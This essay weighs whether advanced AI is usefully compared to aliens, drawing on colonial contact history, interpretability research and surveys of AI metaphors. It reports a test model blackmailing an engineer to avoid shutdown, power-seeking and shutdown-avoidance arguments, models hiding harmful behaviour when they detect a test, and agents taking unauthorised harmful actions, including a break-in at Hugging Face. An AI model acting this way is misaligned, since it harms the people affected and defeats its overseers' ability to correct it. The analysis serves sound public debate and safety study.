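| Warning | First Spanish ship two years earlier | Centuries of some European contact, and a Dutch warning |
| What the visitors wanted | Conquest | Trade and access to ports |
| New epidemic during the crisis | Smallpox from 1520 | None; cholera came in 1858 |
| Visitors' local allies | Tens of thousands of warriors | None |
| Time to adapt | About two years | Decades |
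| Outcome | Spanish rule | Independence, after a revolution |

Since the two cases differ in every row, we can't tell which difference mattered most. Moctezuma and the Japanese both studied their visitors, so we can't safely conclude that this is why Japan survived. But Japan had far more time, and its visitors sailed away after each meeting.

Japan is the more hopeful precedent for AI, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Japanese could buy steamships, hire foreign engineers and catch up with technology that changed fairly slowly by today's standards. If AI systems help improve their successors, the gap may grow faster than people can learn. Second, adaptation saved the country but destroyed its government and a social class. Officials who expect to lose their positions have a reason to delay reforms their country needs.

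### Equal minds

Both sides in these meetings were human, and neither was more intelligent than the other. Townsend stresses this, drawing on the biologist Jared Diamond's argument that Eurasia had a head start in technology because people there had suitable crops earlier. The cases show what better tools, information and experience can do, but they provide no direct evidence of the effects of greater intelligence.

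Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might replace the conquistadors' experience. This is plausible, but it is an assumption he adds to the history. Cortés had swords, ships and allies, and being clever wouldn't have helped him much if he had arrived alone and unarmed. So even if modest advantages were enough for him, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would find conquest easier unless it also has something like those resources.

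Equal intelligence also helped the weaker side find countermeasures during the fighting. Aztec canoeists learned to zigzag so that the Spaniards couldn't aim at them, and warriors made longer spears to use against horsemen. When the Aztecs captured a cannon they couldn't use, they sank it in the lake. People might be slower to find countermeasures against an opponent that thinks better than they do, or might never find any.

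### Who chose the cases, and who wrote them down?

Encounters that ended in catastrophe are the ones most people know, so they come to mind first. Hawking used Columbus as a warning, and the Tlingit would have made a weaker one. According to Hoopla's summary of J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans had no general military advantage between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. They expanded by deferring to strong states in Asia and Africa and by controlling the sea, and disease helped them in the Americas. If that is right, Afonso's ports are poor evidence that a small force could have taken over Asia.

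The stronger side also wrote most of the records. The best-known story about the conquest of Mexico is that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. Cortés never claimed this in his letters. His former chaplain, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to claim it in print, in 1552. The version in which Cortés was the returning god Quetzalcoatl was not fully formed until the 1560s. Townsend suggests that young Aztec nobles had their own reason to accept such stories, which helped explain why their families had failed to stop the invasion. The story is poor evidence that people would worship aliens, because the Aztecs probably never took the Spaniards for gods.

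Dyck reports that the records for Peru are even thinner. Most of the printed accounts came from Spaniards who hadn't taken part in the conquest. Michaud's account of Japan also relies heavily on Perry's narrative, and Perry had a strong reason to describe his threats as restrained and effective.

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has criticised contact analogies for years, including in her 2013 essay *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented*. She argues that writers on aliens pick a few familiar encounters, repeat simplified versions that historians have since revised, and treat them as forecasts. Much of what Kokotajlo's critics said about disease, allies and failed expeditions was a similar objection. He did better than most writers who use these analogies, because he rejected the story about gods and kept reading after publishing.

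Scholars in Indigenous studies have a more basic objection. A group that included Kim TallBear and David Delgado Shorter wrote a statement for a 2018 workshop on SETI in Berkeley, questioning the field's use of words such as "intelligence" and "civilisation". Colonisers had used the same words to rank peoples and to justify taking their land. The group also asked whether listening in on others without their consent is as innocent as astronomers assume. Their argument is a reason to be careful about calling aliens "superior", as the 2014 article does, since many Spaniards concluded from their better swords that they were better people.

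### One precedent or many scenarios?

Another approach is to stop looking for the right precedent. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, complained that discussions of contact usually assume one scenario, which comes from the author's hopes or fears. They listed many scenarios and sorted them by their effect on us:

- Contact could be beneficial if we merely learned that aliens exist, if they taught us science or helped us to avoid a catastrophe, or if they attacked and we won.
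- It could be neutral if we never noticed them, or if they turned out to be dull or a mild nuisance.
- It could be harmful if they attacked, enslaved or ate us, if they destroyed us for what they considered the greater good, or if they harmed us by accident, for example through disease or a badly designed AI of their own.

Baum and colleagues list more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones, but they give no probabilities and warn that the count doesn't mean harm is more likely. They wanted to get people used to thinking through many possibilities, who might then recognise the pattern of a real encounter even if the details were new.

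Hawking's example of Columbus fits two categories, deliberate attack and accidental disease. Perry's visit to Japan is harder to classify. His threat hurt nobody at the time, but it contributed to a civil war fifteen years later and led to schools and railways that many Japanese were glad to have two generations on. Classifying an encounter as good or bad for "humanity" hides who gained, who lost and when. Baum and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that aliens might be divided among themselves and humans might be divided over how to respond, so one encounter could have several different outcomes at once.

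Officials can use a list of scenarios to test a plan by asking in how many of them a precaution would help, but without probabilities they can't use it to decide how much to spend. For AI, control over computing power would help against a hostile system or a careless one, but would do little for workers who lose their jobs to a system that behaves perfectly. Historical cases can add details that the list leaves out. For example, officials who have read about the Tlaxcalans might ask what happens to an alliance after the common enemy has lost.

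## Is an AI system enough like an alien for the comparison to hold?

People who compare advanced AI to aliens usually mean that it would have a different kind of mind from ours, whereas Cortés and the Aztecs had the same kind, as did Perry and the Japanese. Critics of the comparison point to at least five differences between AI and aliens: people build AI, it learns from human writing, companies own many copies of it, it improves in steps, and it may have no aims of its own. All five are at least partly real, but each has a reply, and a difference that rules out one use of the comparison may barely affect another.

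### People build it

Nobody on Earth designed the aliens in the 2014 article, whereas engineers choose an AI system's structure and training data, decide which behaviour to reward, and can test the result before they release it. So we ought to know much more about an AI system than about visitors whose bodies, history and wishes are unknown.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers grow an AI more than they design it. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and nobody writes those numbers or knows what most of them do. Similarly, a dog breeder can get a bigger dog without understanding a single gene. But the breeder still knows much more about next year's puppies than about animals from another planet, which suggests that developers also know more about their next AI than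 they would about an alien.

Hinton doubts that AI will be nice to us, partly because companies are competing to build the smartest system. According to Lichtenberg, he compared this race to evolution, which made people loyal to their own group and often vicious to others.

Unlike natural selection, though, the market for AI may reward safety, because companies need customers. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses self-driving cars. Of the four companies it considers, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Four companies are a small sample, and a car crash is much easier to notice than a bad motive in an AI system.

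### It learns from human writing

Aliens would know about us only what they had picked up from a distance, whereas a language model starts with our books, arguments and jokes. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application, for example, is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the system's answers.

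One reply is that AI can learn without human examples. *The Problem* (2024), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any person, without seeing any human games. Hinton expects language models to learn this way too. A model could reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another belief, and developers could use the inconsistency to train it further, with no new text.

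This should work well in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. It is less promising in politics, because beliefs can be consistent and still false, as in some conspiracy theories.

The other reply is that human writing can pass on human faults. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch, Hinton cited a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off, and said it had got the idea from text on the internet. He didn't mention that the engineer was fictional and that researchers had set up the situation as a test. But if he is right about where the idea came from, the example counts against calling the system alien, because blackmail is a human fault that an alien might not have thought of.

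### Companies own it, in many copies

Aliens would presumably come on their own behalf, whereas an AI system belongs to a company that can retrain or withdraw it. There is also no single AI to meet. One system may be holding a million conversations at once while its rivals compete for the same customers, and next year's version may behave quite differently.

Baum and colleagues pointed out that aliens might be divided too, so the number of AI systems isn't a serious difference in itself. Hinton thinks copying makes AI stranger and more powerful. Thousands of copies of the same network can each learn from different data, then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their internal numbers. People can't do this because every brain is different. Hinton estimated that a person passes on about 100 bits of information in a sentence, while copies of a system with a trillion internal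 numbers could share trillions of bits.

No human group can pool its learning like that, and an alien species that could would seem very strange to us. But at present the pooling mostly happens when a company trains a system, and the company chooses when to do this and what data to use. Hinton's argument is therefore better evidence of how much power the owner might gain than of what the copies would do for themselves.

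Owning something also doesn't guarantee control of it. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, and automated trading programs, all owned by firms, probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor use the crash as an example of successful regulation because it led to new limits on trading, including circuit breakers that automatically halt a market. The limits were useful, but regulators added them after the crash.

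### It improves by steps

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever have an equivalent of the day aliens land. They distinguish four stages, each with its own delays: inventing a method, making useful products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through society. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working around it. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize one as saying that no threshold of capability "will lead to sudden impacts".

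*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that slow effects at first don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Capability can change fast. MIRI notes that in about a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best.

Both sides could be right, because they are measuring different things. An accountancy firm may need ten years to reorganise itself around AI that already exists, but a criminal who wants to attack the firm needs only the AI. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect gradual changes in jobs and incomes than gradual changes in danger.

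Hinton's 2023 remark that the aliens had already landed and we hadn't noticed is also consistent with AI having no single arrival date. Gradual improvement would help explain why we hadn't noticed.

### It may have no aims of its own

Aliens who crossed the galaxy to reach us would presumably want something. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If they are right, AI will not want anything from us, any more than a stock exchange does, and the comparison with aliens fails in this respect.

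Hinton replies that anyone who gives an AI system a task has to let it set smaller goals along the way. For example, someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Power is useful for almost any task, and a system can't finish a task while it is switched off, so a capable system may try to gain power and stay switched on whatever its task is. He says the system would work this out rather than act on instinct.

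Hinton's argument doesn't require the system to have feelings. A chess program will take your queen without any desire to win. But the argument leaves out the other things that restrain people on the way to the airport. Most travellers who are late don't steal a car, because they have other values and because there are police. Hinton has shown why a system might seek power, but how strongly it does so depends on what else developers have trained it to avoid and on what it can do without being caught or stopped.

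A person would also give an AI system its main task, at least at first, whereas nobody on Earth gives orders to Russell's aliens. One of the dangers on Amodei's list was that his "country of geniuses" would do whatever anyone told it to.

### AI as a cultural and social technology

The political scientist Farrell, the psychologist Gopnik, the statistician Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans group large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, combines what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, so a baker can act on the price of flour without knowing anything about the harvest. A large model similarly summarises an enormous amount of written culture and lets people rearrange it, though it loses some detail.

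Farrell and colleagues think people find systems like these hard to understand and so turn them into characters. They describe chatbots as successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Shalizi (2025) wrote more bluntly on his website, describing language models less as minds than as "a new form of information retrieval".

On this view, the other party to a conversation with an AI model is other people. The model is no more a visitor than a market price is, so it makes no sense to ask how we should receive it. Farrell and his co-authors would prefer us to ask who profits when a company sells summaries of other people's writing, and whether culture will become more uniform, since the models are most accurate about whatever is common in their data. Earlier societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel laws, and to banking crises with deposit insurance. People had to fight for these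 institutions, and Farrell and his co-authors expect that people will have to fight for new ones to deal with AI.

Farrell and Shalizi say that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions but still look monstrous to the people they harm. A reader could accept their whole account and still be as worried as Hinton, though about different things.

The account is weakest when applied to AI agents. The 2025 article contrasted large models with more "agentive" systems, and said that the models have no conception of truth and simply sample and generate text and images. It compared them to library card catalogues. Since then, companies have increasingly trained the same kind of model to use tools and finish long tasks on its own, which a card catalogue cannot do. The article allowed that future systems could be agents and said that we could debate how to deal with those separately, but by late 2026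 that debate is harder to postpone.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet, so they don't mean it is unimportant. They use the term to describe today's AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future, and to advise treating it as a tool that people can and should control. They contrast this view with both hopeful and frightening visions of AI, which tend to treat it as "a separate species".

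Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the comparison should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who are using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people, although they accept that people add almost nothing to AI's performance in chess and a few other areas where speed decides the result.

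Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Hinton and MIRI that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but disagree with them about where to intervene. Capable systems might gain power, and powerful systems might then escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think we can't stop capable systems from gaining power, so they look for ways to give a powerful system good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing it from becoming powerful. They recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and stopping it automatically if something goes wrong.

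In September 2025, they added in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that a system couldn't escape these limits by improving its own design, because many of the limits lie outside the system. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) answers a critic who thought AI looked fairly normal in the economy but was dangerous enough to justify restrictions on what companies can release. They preferred to make society more resilient instead.

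People meeting aliens would want to know what the visitors are like and whether to trust them. With an AI system, Narayanan and Kapoor would instead ask what we have connected it to and who can disconnect it. In their view, AI arrives only through a long series of decisions by companies, hospitals, schools and governments, each of which could decide differently.

Their advice depends on those organisations keeping control, even when handing more of it to AI would be cheaper or faster. They expect market forces and regulation to keep most organisations careful, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and armies may feel the strongest pressure to remove human checks.

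### The case for likeness

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because training rewards an AI system for what it does, the system can produce humanlike speech without humanlike motives, just as a sober actor can convincingly play a drunk. They use human evolution to show how far motives can differ from what a process selects for. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave people a liking for sweet food and sex, and now people drink diet cola and use contraception. Similarly, an AI trained to give kind answers might be pursuing another goal that happened to produce kind answers during training.

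This is the best reason to call a fluent, polite machine alien, because it explains why politeness is such weak evidence of its motives. This reason doesn't show that the hidden motives would be hostile or even strange. Evolution also produced parents who love their children, which is fairly close to what it was selecting for. Developers also have an advantage over evolution, because they can look inside the system and correct it every week. MIRI nevertheless considers it very likely that a superintelligence built with current methods would pursue the wrong goals.

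The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses "alien" in a weaker sense. In *Nexus* (2024), he suggests that AI should stand for "alien intelligence" because the systems increasingly reach decisions in ways that no human designed. His best example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert commentators thought was a mistake but which helped AlphaGo win. The move illustrates unfamiliar thinking well, but such moves can become familiar to people within a few years. Shin and colleagues found that Go professionals studied such programs and played better as a result.

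Hinton spends more time on people who say AI systems don't think at all. When an interviewer raised a study by Apple researchers, in which reasoning models broke down as puzzles got harder, he replied that people also give up on problems that are much too hard for them, and that we conclude they aren't very good at reasoning, not that they can't reason. He answered the objection that language models can't plan and have no model of the world by saying that they were improving at both. He also rejects the idea that AIs can't have genuine desires, and claims that most people's theory of subjective experience is completely wrong.

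Calling AI an alien being implies both that it has a mind and that its mind is foreign to ours. Hinton argues mostly that it has a mind, citing as evidence that AI systems get jokes and solve problems much as we do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly that AI is foreign to us. These arguments don't quite support one another, because evidence that AI thinks as we do can strengthen the case that it has a mind while weakening the case that its mind is foreign.

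### What researchers have found inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside an AI system are doing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published by Anthropic, examines the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, that work traced hidden steps of reasoning and found that the model planned ahead when it wrote poetry. Planning a rhyme is evidence against the view that the system only ever considers the next word.

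In the same work, when the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a human explanation for a process that isn't very human.

The most relevant recent study, also from Anthropic, is Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which draws on a theory about the brain called global workspace theory. Most of what the brain does is hidden from us, such as adjusting our posture, but we can describe and control some of it, such as a plan about where to go shopping (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). According to the theory, we can describe and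 control information when the brain puts it in a shared space that many specialised processes can read.

To look for something similar in a language model, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a slight change to the model's internal state, partway through its calculations, would affect the chance of each possible word at that point or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to remove the effects of any one context. This produced a list of words that the model is ready to produce, whether or not it does.

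In one test, researchers asked the model to count to five while introspecting deeply. Its answer contained only the numbers, but the list of its internal states also included "halfway" and "done", which weren't in the request either. When the researchers suppressed this set of states, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The model therefore seems to use these states for some of its thinking, and they look quite similar to ours.

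There are several reasons not to make too much of the likeness:

- The method can find only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. A concept with no human name would be invisible to it, so some of the resemblance comes from the method.
- Most of the model's internal features lie outside this workspace. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that some of what a model represents may correspond to no human concept at all.
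- The brain's workspace depends on signals that go round in loops, while the study describes information that passes through the model in one direction.
- Anthropic was studying its own product, although the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned the researchers while the report was still changing, and published a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

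Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Their study can show that a model uses certain information to reason and report, but the model could use that information in the same way whether or not it experienced anything. The study therefore can't settle the disagreement between Hinton and Gary Marcus over whether AI systems are beings.

Shared concepts don't imply shared motives. A con artist understands trust at least as well as his victim does. In safety tests, researchers found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in the model's internal states that didn't appear in its answers. They also found "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised it was being tested. When they removed those states, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence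 of good motives than it seems, whether or not the system is alien.

But the same study contains some of the best evidence against the alien comparison. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its internal processing. Removing those words undid most of the improvement. We could never do this to an alien, but success with today's models doesn't guarantee that it would work on a system clever enough to notice what we are doing.

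Outside the laboratory, AI agents took several harmful actions in 2026 that nobody had authorised. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses incidents involving Hugging Face, the software repository RubyGems and an Australian government health portal. Such incidents show that a system can be dangerous because it pursues a task in ways its owner doesn't want, but not that it has lasting aims of its own, since an agent can do the same damage by pursuing its assigned task too aggressively. The Hugging Face attack also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, because the attack began in a test.

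### Which uses do the differences damage?

The table gives a judgement of how much each difference weakens each of the three uses of the comparison.

| Difference | Accusing people of neglect | Exploring reactions | Describing what AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build it | Slightly | Somewhat, because we could refuse to build it | A lot, where the description predicts motives |
| It learns from human writing | Slightly | Slightly | A lot for its concepts, less for its motives |
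| Companies own it, in many copies | Somewhat, because the duty falls on particular companies and governments | A lot, because there is no single visitor to meet | Somewhat |
| It improves by steps | Somewhat, because we can learn as we go | A lot, for reactions to a sudden arrival | Hardly at all |
| It may have no aims of its own | Somewhat, because one route to disaster closes | A lot, for bargaining or earning its goodwill | A lot |

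AI's human origin weakens the comparison with aliens mainly as a way to predict motives. If we learned that engineers in California had built Hinton's approaching fleet and trained its crew on our books, we would have much less reason to expect the crew to behave like conquistadors. We would have to ask what the engineers had rewarded and whether the training had worked. We would still want to prepare, and we would probably be angrier that nobody had. Similarly, if a virus escapes from a laboratory, its origin helps scientists work out what it might do, but governments would still want vaccines.

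Doubt that AI will have aims of its own is a stronger defence against the charge of neglect, because it directly affects how likely disaster seems. Someone who is confident that AI will never pursue anything of its own can reasonably put the chance of disaster lower in the worked example. It shouldn't be zero, since people could still use the system to do harm or carelessly connect it to something important.

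## What does talk of aliens do to the public debate about AI?

A comparison can be partly true and still mislead people. "Alien" may be a fair word for some of AlphaGo's moves, but a voter who hears it may picture spaceships, which won't help them judge a bill about auditors. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) warns that the metaphors we choose for AI can make us fear it needlessly or fail to guard against its risks, and critics say the alien image does both.

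A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by how the same facts are described. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of AI metaphors by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, gives an example from crime policy. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on policies resembling public health measures. Most of the second group still preferred law and order, but by a smaller majority.

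Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI and asked what each one draws policymakers' attention to. Calling AI a product suggests product safety rules, and calling it a substitute for labour raises questions about retraining and compensation. His example of the alien is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories that became a joke among AI researchers. He thinks this comparison emphasises inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. Those are reasons to be careful, but they don't suggest any particular law. Catastrophic risk is a separate entry in his list, so people can discuss the danger without mentioning aliens.

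Maas doesn't want people to give up analogies. He thinks an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is stricter. According to a commentary published by the National Education Policy Center, she warned in a 2024 essay in *Science* against sloppy talk that had captured the imagination of the public and policymakers. She wanted metaphors that accurately present AI as computation that simulates specific tasks.

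Mitchell has also discussed a much milder use of the alien image. In August 2026 a Quanta Magazine podcast described babies and animals as other kinds of "alien intelligence", and she explained how psychologists' methods for studying them could help researchers test AI. The programme also recalled a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. Used this way, "alien" is a useful and unthreatening reminder that a correct answer may not come from the kind of thinking we expect.

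### What people compare AI to

Few Americans seem to compare AI to aliens unprompted. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…", collecting 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted nearly 11,800 usable answers into 20 common metaphors. The most popular were a tool and a brain (10 per cent each), a search engine (9 per cent), and an assistant and a robot (8 per cent each). Animals made up 2 per cent, gods 1 per cent and thieves 0.5 per cent.

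The researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and none of the 20 groups of answers was about aliens. About a tenth of the answers didn't fit any group, so a few may have mentioned aliens. A question about how AI works is also more likely to prompt comparisons to calculators than to aliens.

Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 per cent. The metaphors' average warmth, which the researchers measured with software that compares word meanings, rose by 41 per cent. By comparing AI to an alien fleet, Hinton is therefore asking people to swap an increasingly friendly picture of AI for a hostile one, although the friendly picture may have changed since the incidents of 2026.

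People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Demographics, AI use and the date of the survey explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and the attitudes they implied, raised this to 21 per cent. For willingness to adopt AI, the figure rose from 10 to 18 per cent. This doesn't show that metaphors affect trust, since someone who already thinks AI companies steal artists' work will naturally choose "thief".

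### Does the wording change people's minds?

Experiments are better evidence, because researchers decide who reads what. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version in which AI systems "think" and "make decisions", and the other half read the same content without the human-like wording. A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. The analysis covers the 815 people who passed a reading test.

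The human-like wording made almost no difference. On 12 of 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm and whether humans could lose control of AI, the evidence favoured no effect, and on the other it was inconclusive. But the 97 people who read the alarming articles came to think AI was worse for society and to have less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about losing control of AI changed, though this is the fear that Hinton's alien fleet is meant to provoke.

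The result on safety testing is less reliable than it looks, because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and there was no comparison group for these readers. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, came closer to measuring support for regulation. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, the researchers described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as autonomous made people see AI in general as more threatening but had no effect on the policies they preferred. Describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects on both. Aliens who crossed space to visit us would presumably be autonomous and sentient, so these results are a reason to doubt that talk of aliens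 wins much support for new laws, even if it makes people more afraid.

No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of the alien image. Making Science Public (2025), a blog, says that academic work on AI metaphors has grown rapidly, with dozens of papers, so such an experiment may well exist or appear soon. Without one, claims that the image rouses or misleads the public are mostly guesses.

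People's opinion of existing law may affect their support for AI regulation more than any image does. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed survey answers and found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought the European Union's current rules went far enough. This is also a correlation, but it suggests campaigners might achieve more by explaining what the law leaves out than by describing an alien fleet.

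### A ship with no builder

Someone who thinks of AI as an alien fleet, which has no manufacturer on Earth, may forget that companies decide what to build, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. *Language of algorithms agency metaphors deliberations in AI* (2025) argues more broadly that much discussion of AI concentrates on "machine intelligence" and neglects the people, policies and practices around it. The omission may suit the companies, because it draws attention away from their legal liability for faulty products, such as software supplied to a hospital.

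Defenders of the alien image can cite Hou and colleagues' findings on blame. Participants read about harms involving AI, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant's customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. Neither the human-like wording nor the alarming articles changed how much responsibility they gave developers. Calling AI an alien goes further than saying it "thinks", so this doesn't show that the alien image is harmless, but people seem harder to distract from companies' responsibility than critics fear.

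The comparison may also make AI's arrival seem inevitable, because in the usual story the aliens are already on their way. This impression also has other sources. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an "avalanche" of company blog posts, media coverage and expert claims telling the public that true AI has finally arrived.

Russell can fairly reply that he meant to provoke action and told his first audience that we have some say over AI. But the joke about the out-of-office reply works without that qualification, so people can repeat the joke and forget the qualification. This charge is better founded than the one about companies, because the story leaves out the option of stopping. We don't know whether the story makes listeners more resigned.

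### The laughter problem

Politicians may avoid a subject that makes their colleagues laugh. Stephen Metcalfe heard sniggering when he asked a British minister about alien life, and Omaar used the idea of an alien invasion to make preparing for an AI catastrophe sound silly. Anyone who warns about AI is already asking people to accept one thing they know from films, and comparing AI to aliens adds a second.

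Speakers who stop comparing AI to aliens still don't have a neutral vocabulary for it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rebel. She also argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. The researchers who used it in a 1955 funding proposal needed a label that would cover several different problems and appeal to their funder.

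Fiction can also attract people who would never read a technical paper. The film that prompted the 2014 article probably helped it reach newspaper readers, as did its famous authors. An unknown official who made the same joke in a committee room might not get the same attention.

### Aliens and immigrants

"Alien" is also a legal word for a foreigner, and American immigration law still uses it. Yuval Noah Harari had earlier suggested that AI should stand for "alien intelligence", and at Davos in January 2026 he compared AIs to immigrants. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told leaders that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis involving millions of AIs that travel at the speed of light and need no visas.

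Harari said AI immigrants would bring benefits, such as doctors and teachers. But he listed the usual complaints about human immigrants, that they might take jobs, change the culture and be politically disloyal. He wasn't sure these were true of all human immigrants, but said they would definitely be true of AI. He asked how people who dislike their child dating an immigrant would feel about their child having an AI boyfriend.

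In the speech, Harari applied to machines the fears that some people have about foreigners. He did not fully endorse those fears, but his argument is most persuasive to listeners who share them. Other listeners heard a famous historian repeat a list of accusations against immigrants while only mildly questioning them. People who come to think of AI as a disloyal foreigner could also become more suspicious of actual foreigners. Neither effect seems to have been measured.

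Harari's comparison holds up better than Hinton's fleet against the other criticisms, though. Harari said the AI immigrants would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China, so listeners know who owns them. He also ended by asking whether each country would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to hold property and file lawsuits. A government can refuse, which would mean making a decision about AI instead of waiting for it.

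Americans who have been persuaded to fear a powerful outsider may think of China first, although defenders of the comparison with space aliens can say that an alien fleet, unlike an immigrant, is foreign to everybody.

### Does an unfamiliar danger need a vivid image?

The main defence of the alien image is that people can't prepare for something they can't imagine. Nobody has met a machine much more intelligent than a person, and a phrase such as "loss of control" gives most people nothing to picture. Maas accepts that metaphors can serve as "intuition pumps", which prompt a quick judgement, for people who lack the interest, expertise or time to study a new technology. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) also calls metaphors valuable intuition pumps, but objects to articles that say AI will certainly have some effect because it is just like something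 else.

By that standard, it is reasonable to start a conversation with the alien image but bad to end there. The 2014 article used the image after an argument about what machines might do. Someone who starts with the image and never gives an argument is asking people to fear AI because they would fear aliens.

The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that plain warnings can change people's minds without mentioning aliens. But the researchers paid each participant $16.50 to read the articles and excluded those who hadn't understood them. A vivid image mainly helps reach people who would otherwise read nothing, and the experiment couldn't test that effect.

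The alien image was also easier to justify in 2014 than it is now, because Hawking and his co-authors had no real incident to describe. A speaker in late 2026 can talk about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, an incident with a company, a victim and a date. That incident is a much better start to a discussion about testing and supervision, though the alien image may still be useful because the incident doesn't show what a superintelligence would do.

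### An asteroid, a pandemic and a tiger cub

Speakers who want a vivid image of AI can use one other than aliens, and each image suggests different answers about who is responsible and what to do.

| Image | Who is to blame? | Who has control? | What response does it suggest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien fleet | The aliens, if they attack | The aliens | Defend, negotiate or get ready |
| Asteroid | Nobody | Nobody, unless someone can deflect it | One large engineering project |
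| Pandemic | Nobody, or whoever let the virus out | Many people, each to a small extent | Early warning, testing, vaccines and cooperation |
| Tiger cub | The owner | The owner, until it grows up | Give it up, or make sure it is safe while it is small |

An asteroid has no motives, so comparing AI to one avoids the argument about whether AI wants anything. The comparison also doesn't encourage hostility towards any group of people. But it leaves out the AI companies as completely as the alien fleet does, since nobody builds asteroids or makes money from them. It suits people who think the main task is technical research, and it is nearly useless for explaining why a government might regulate a company.

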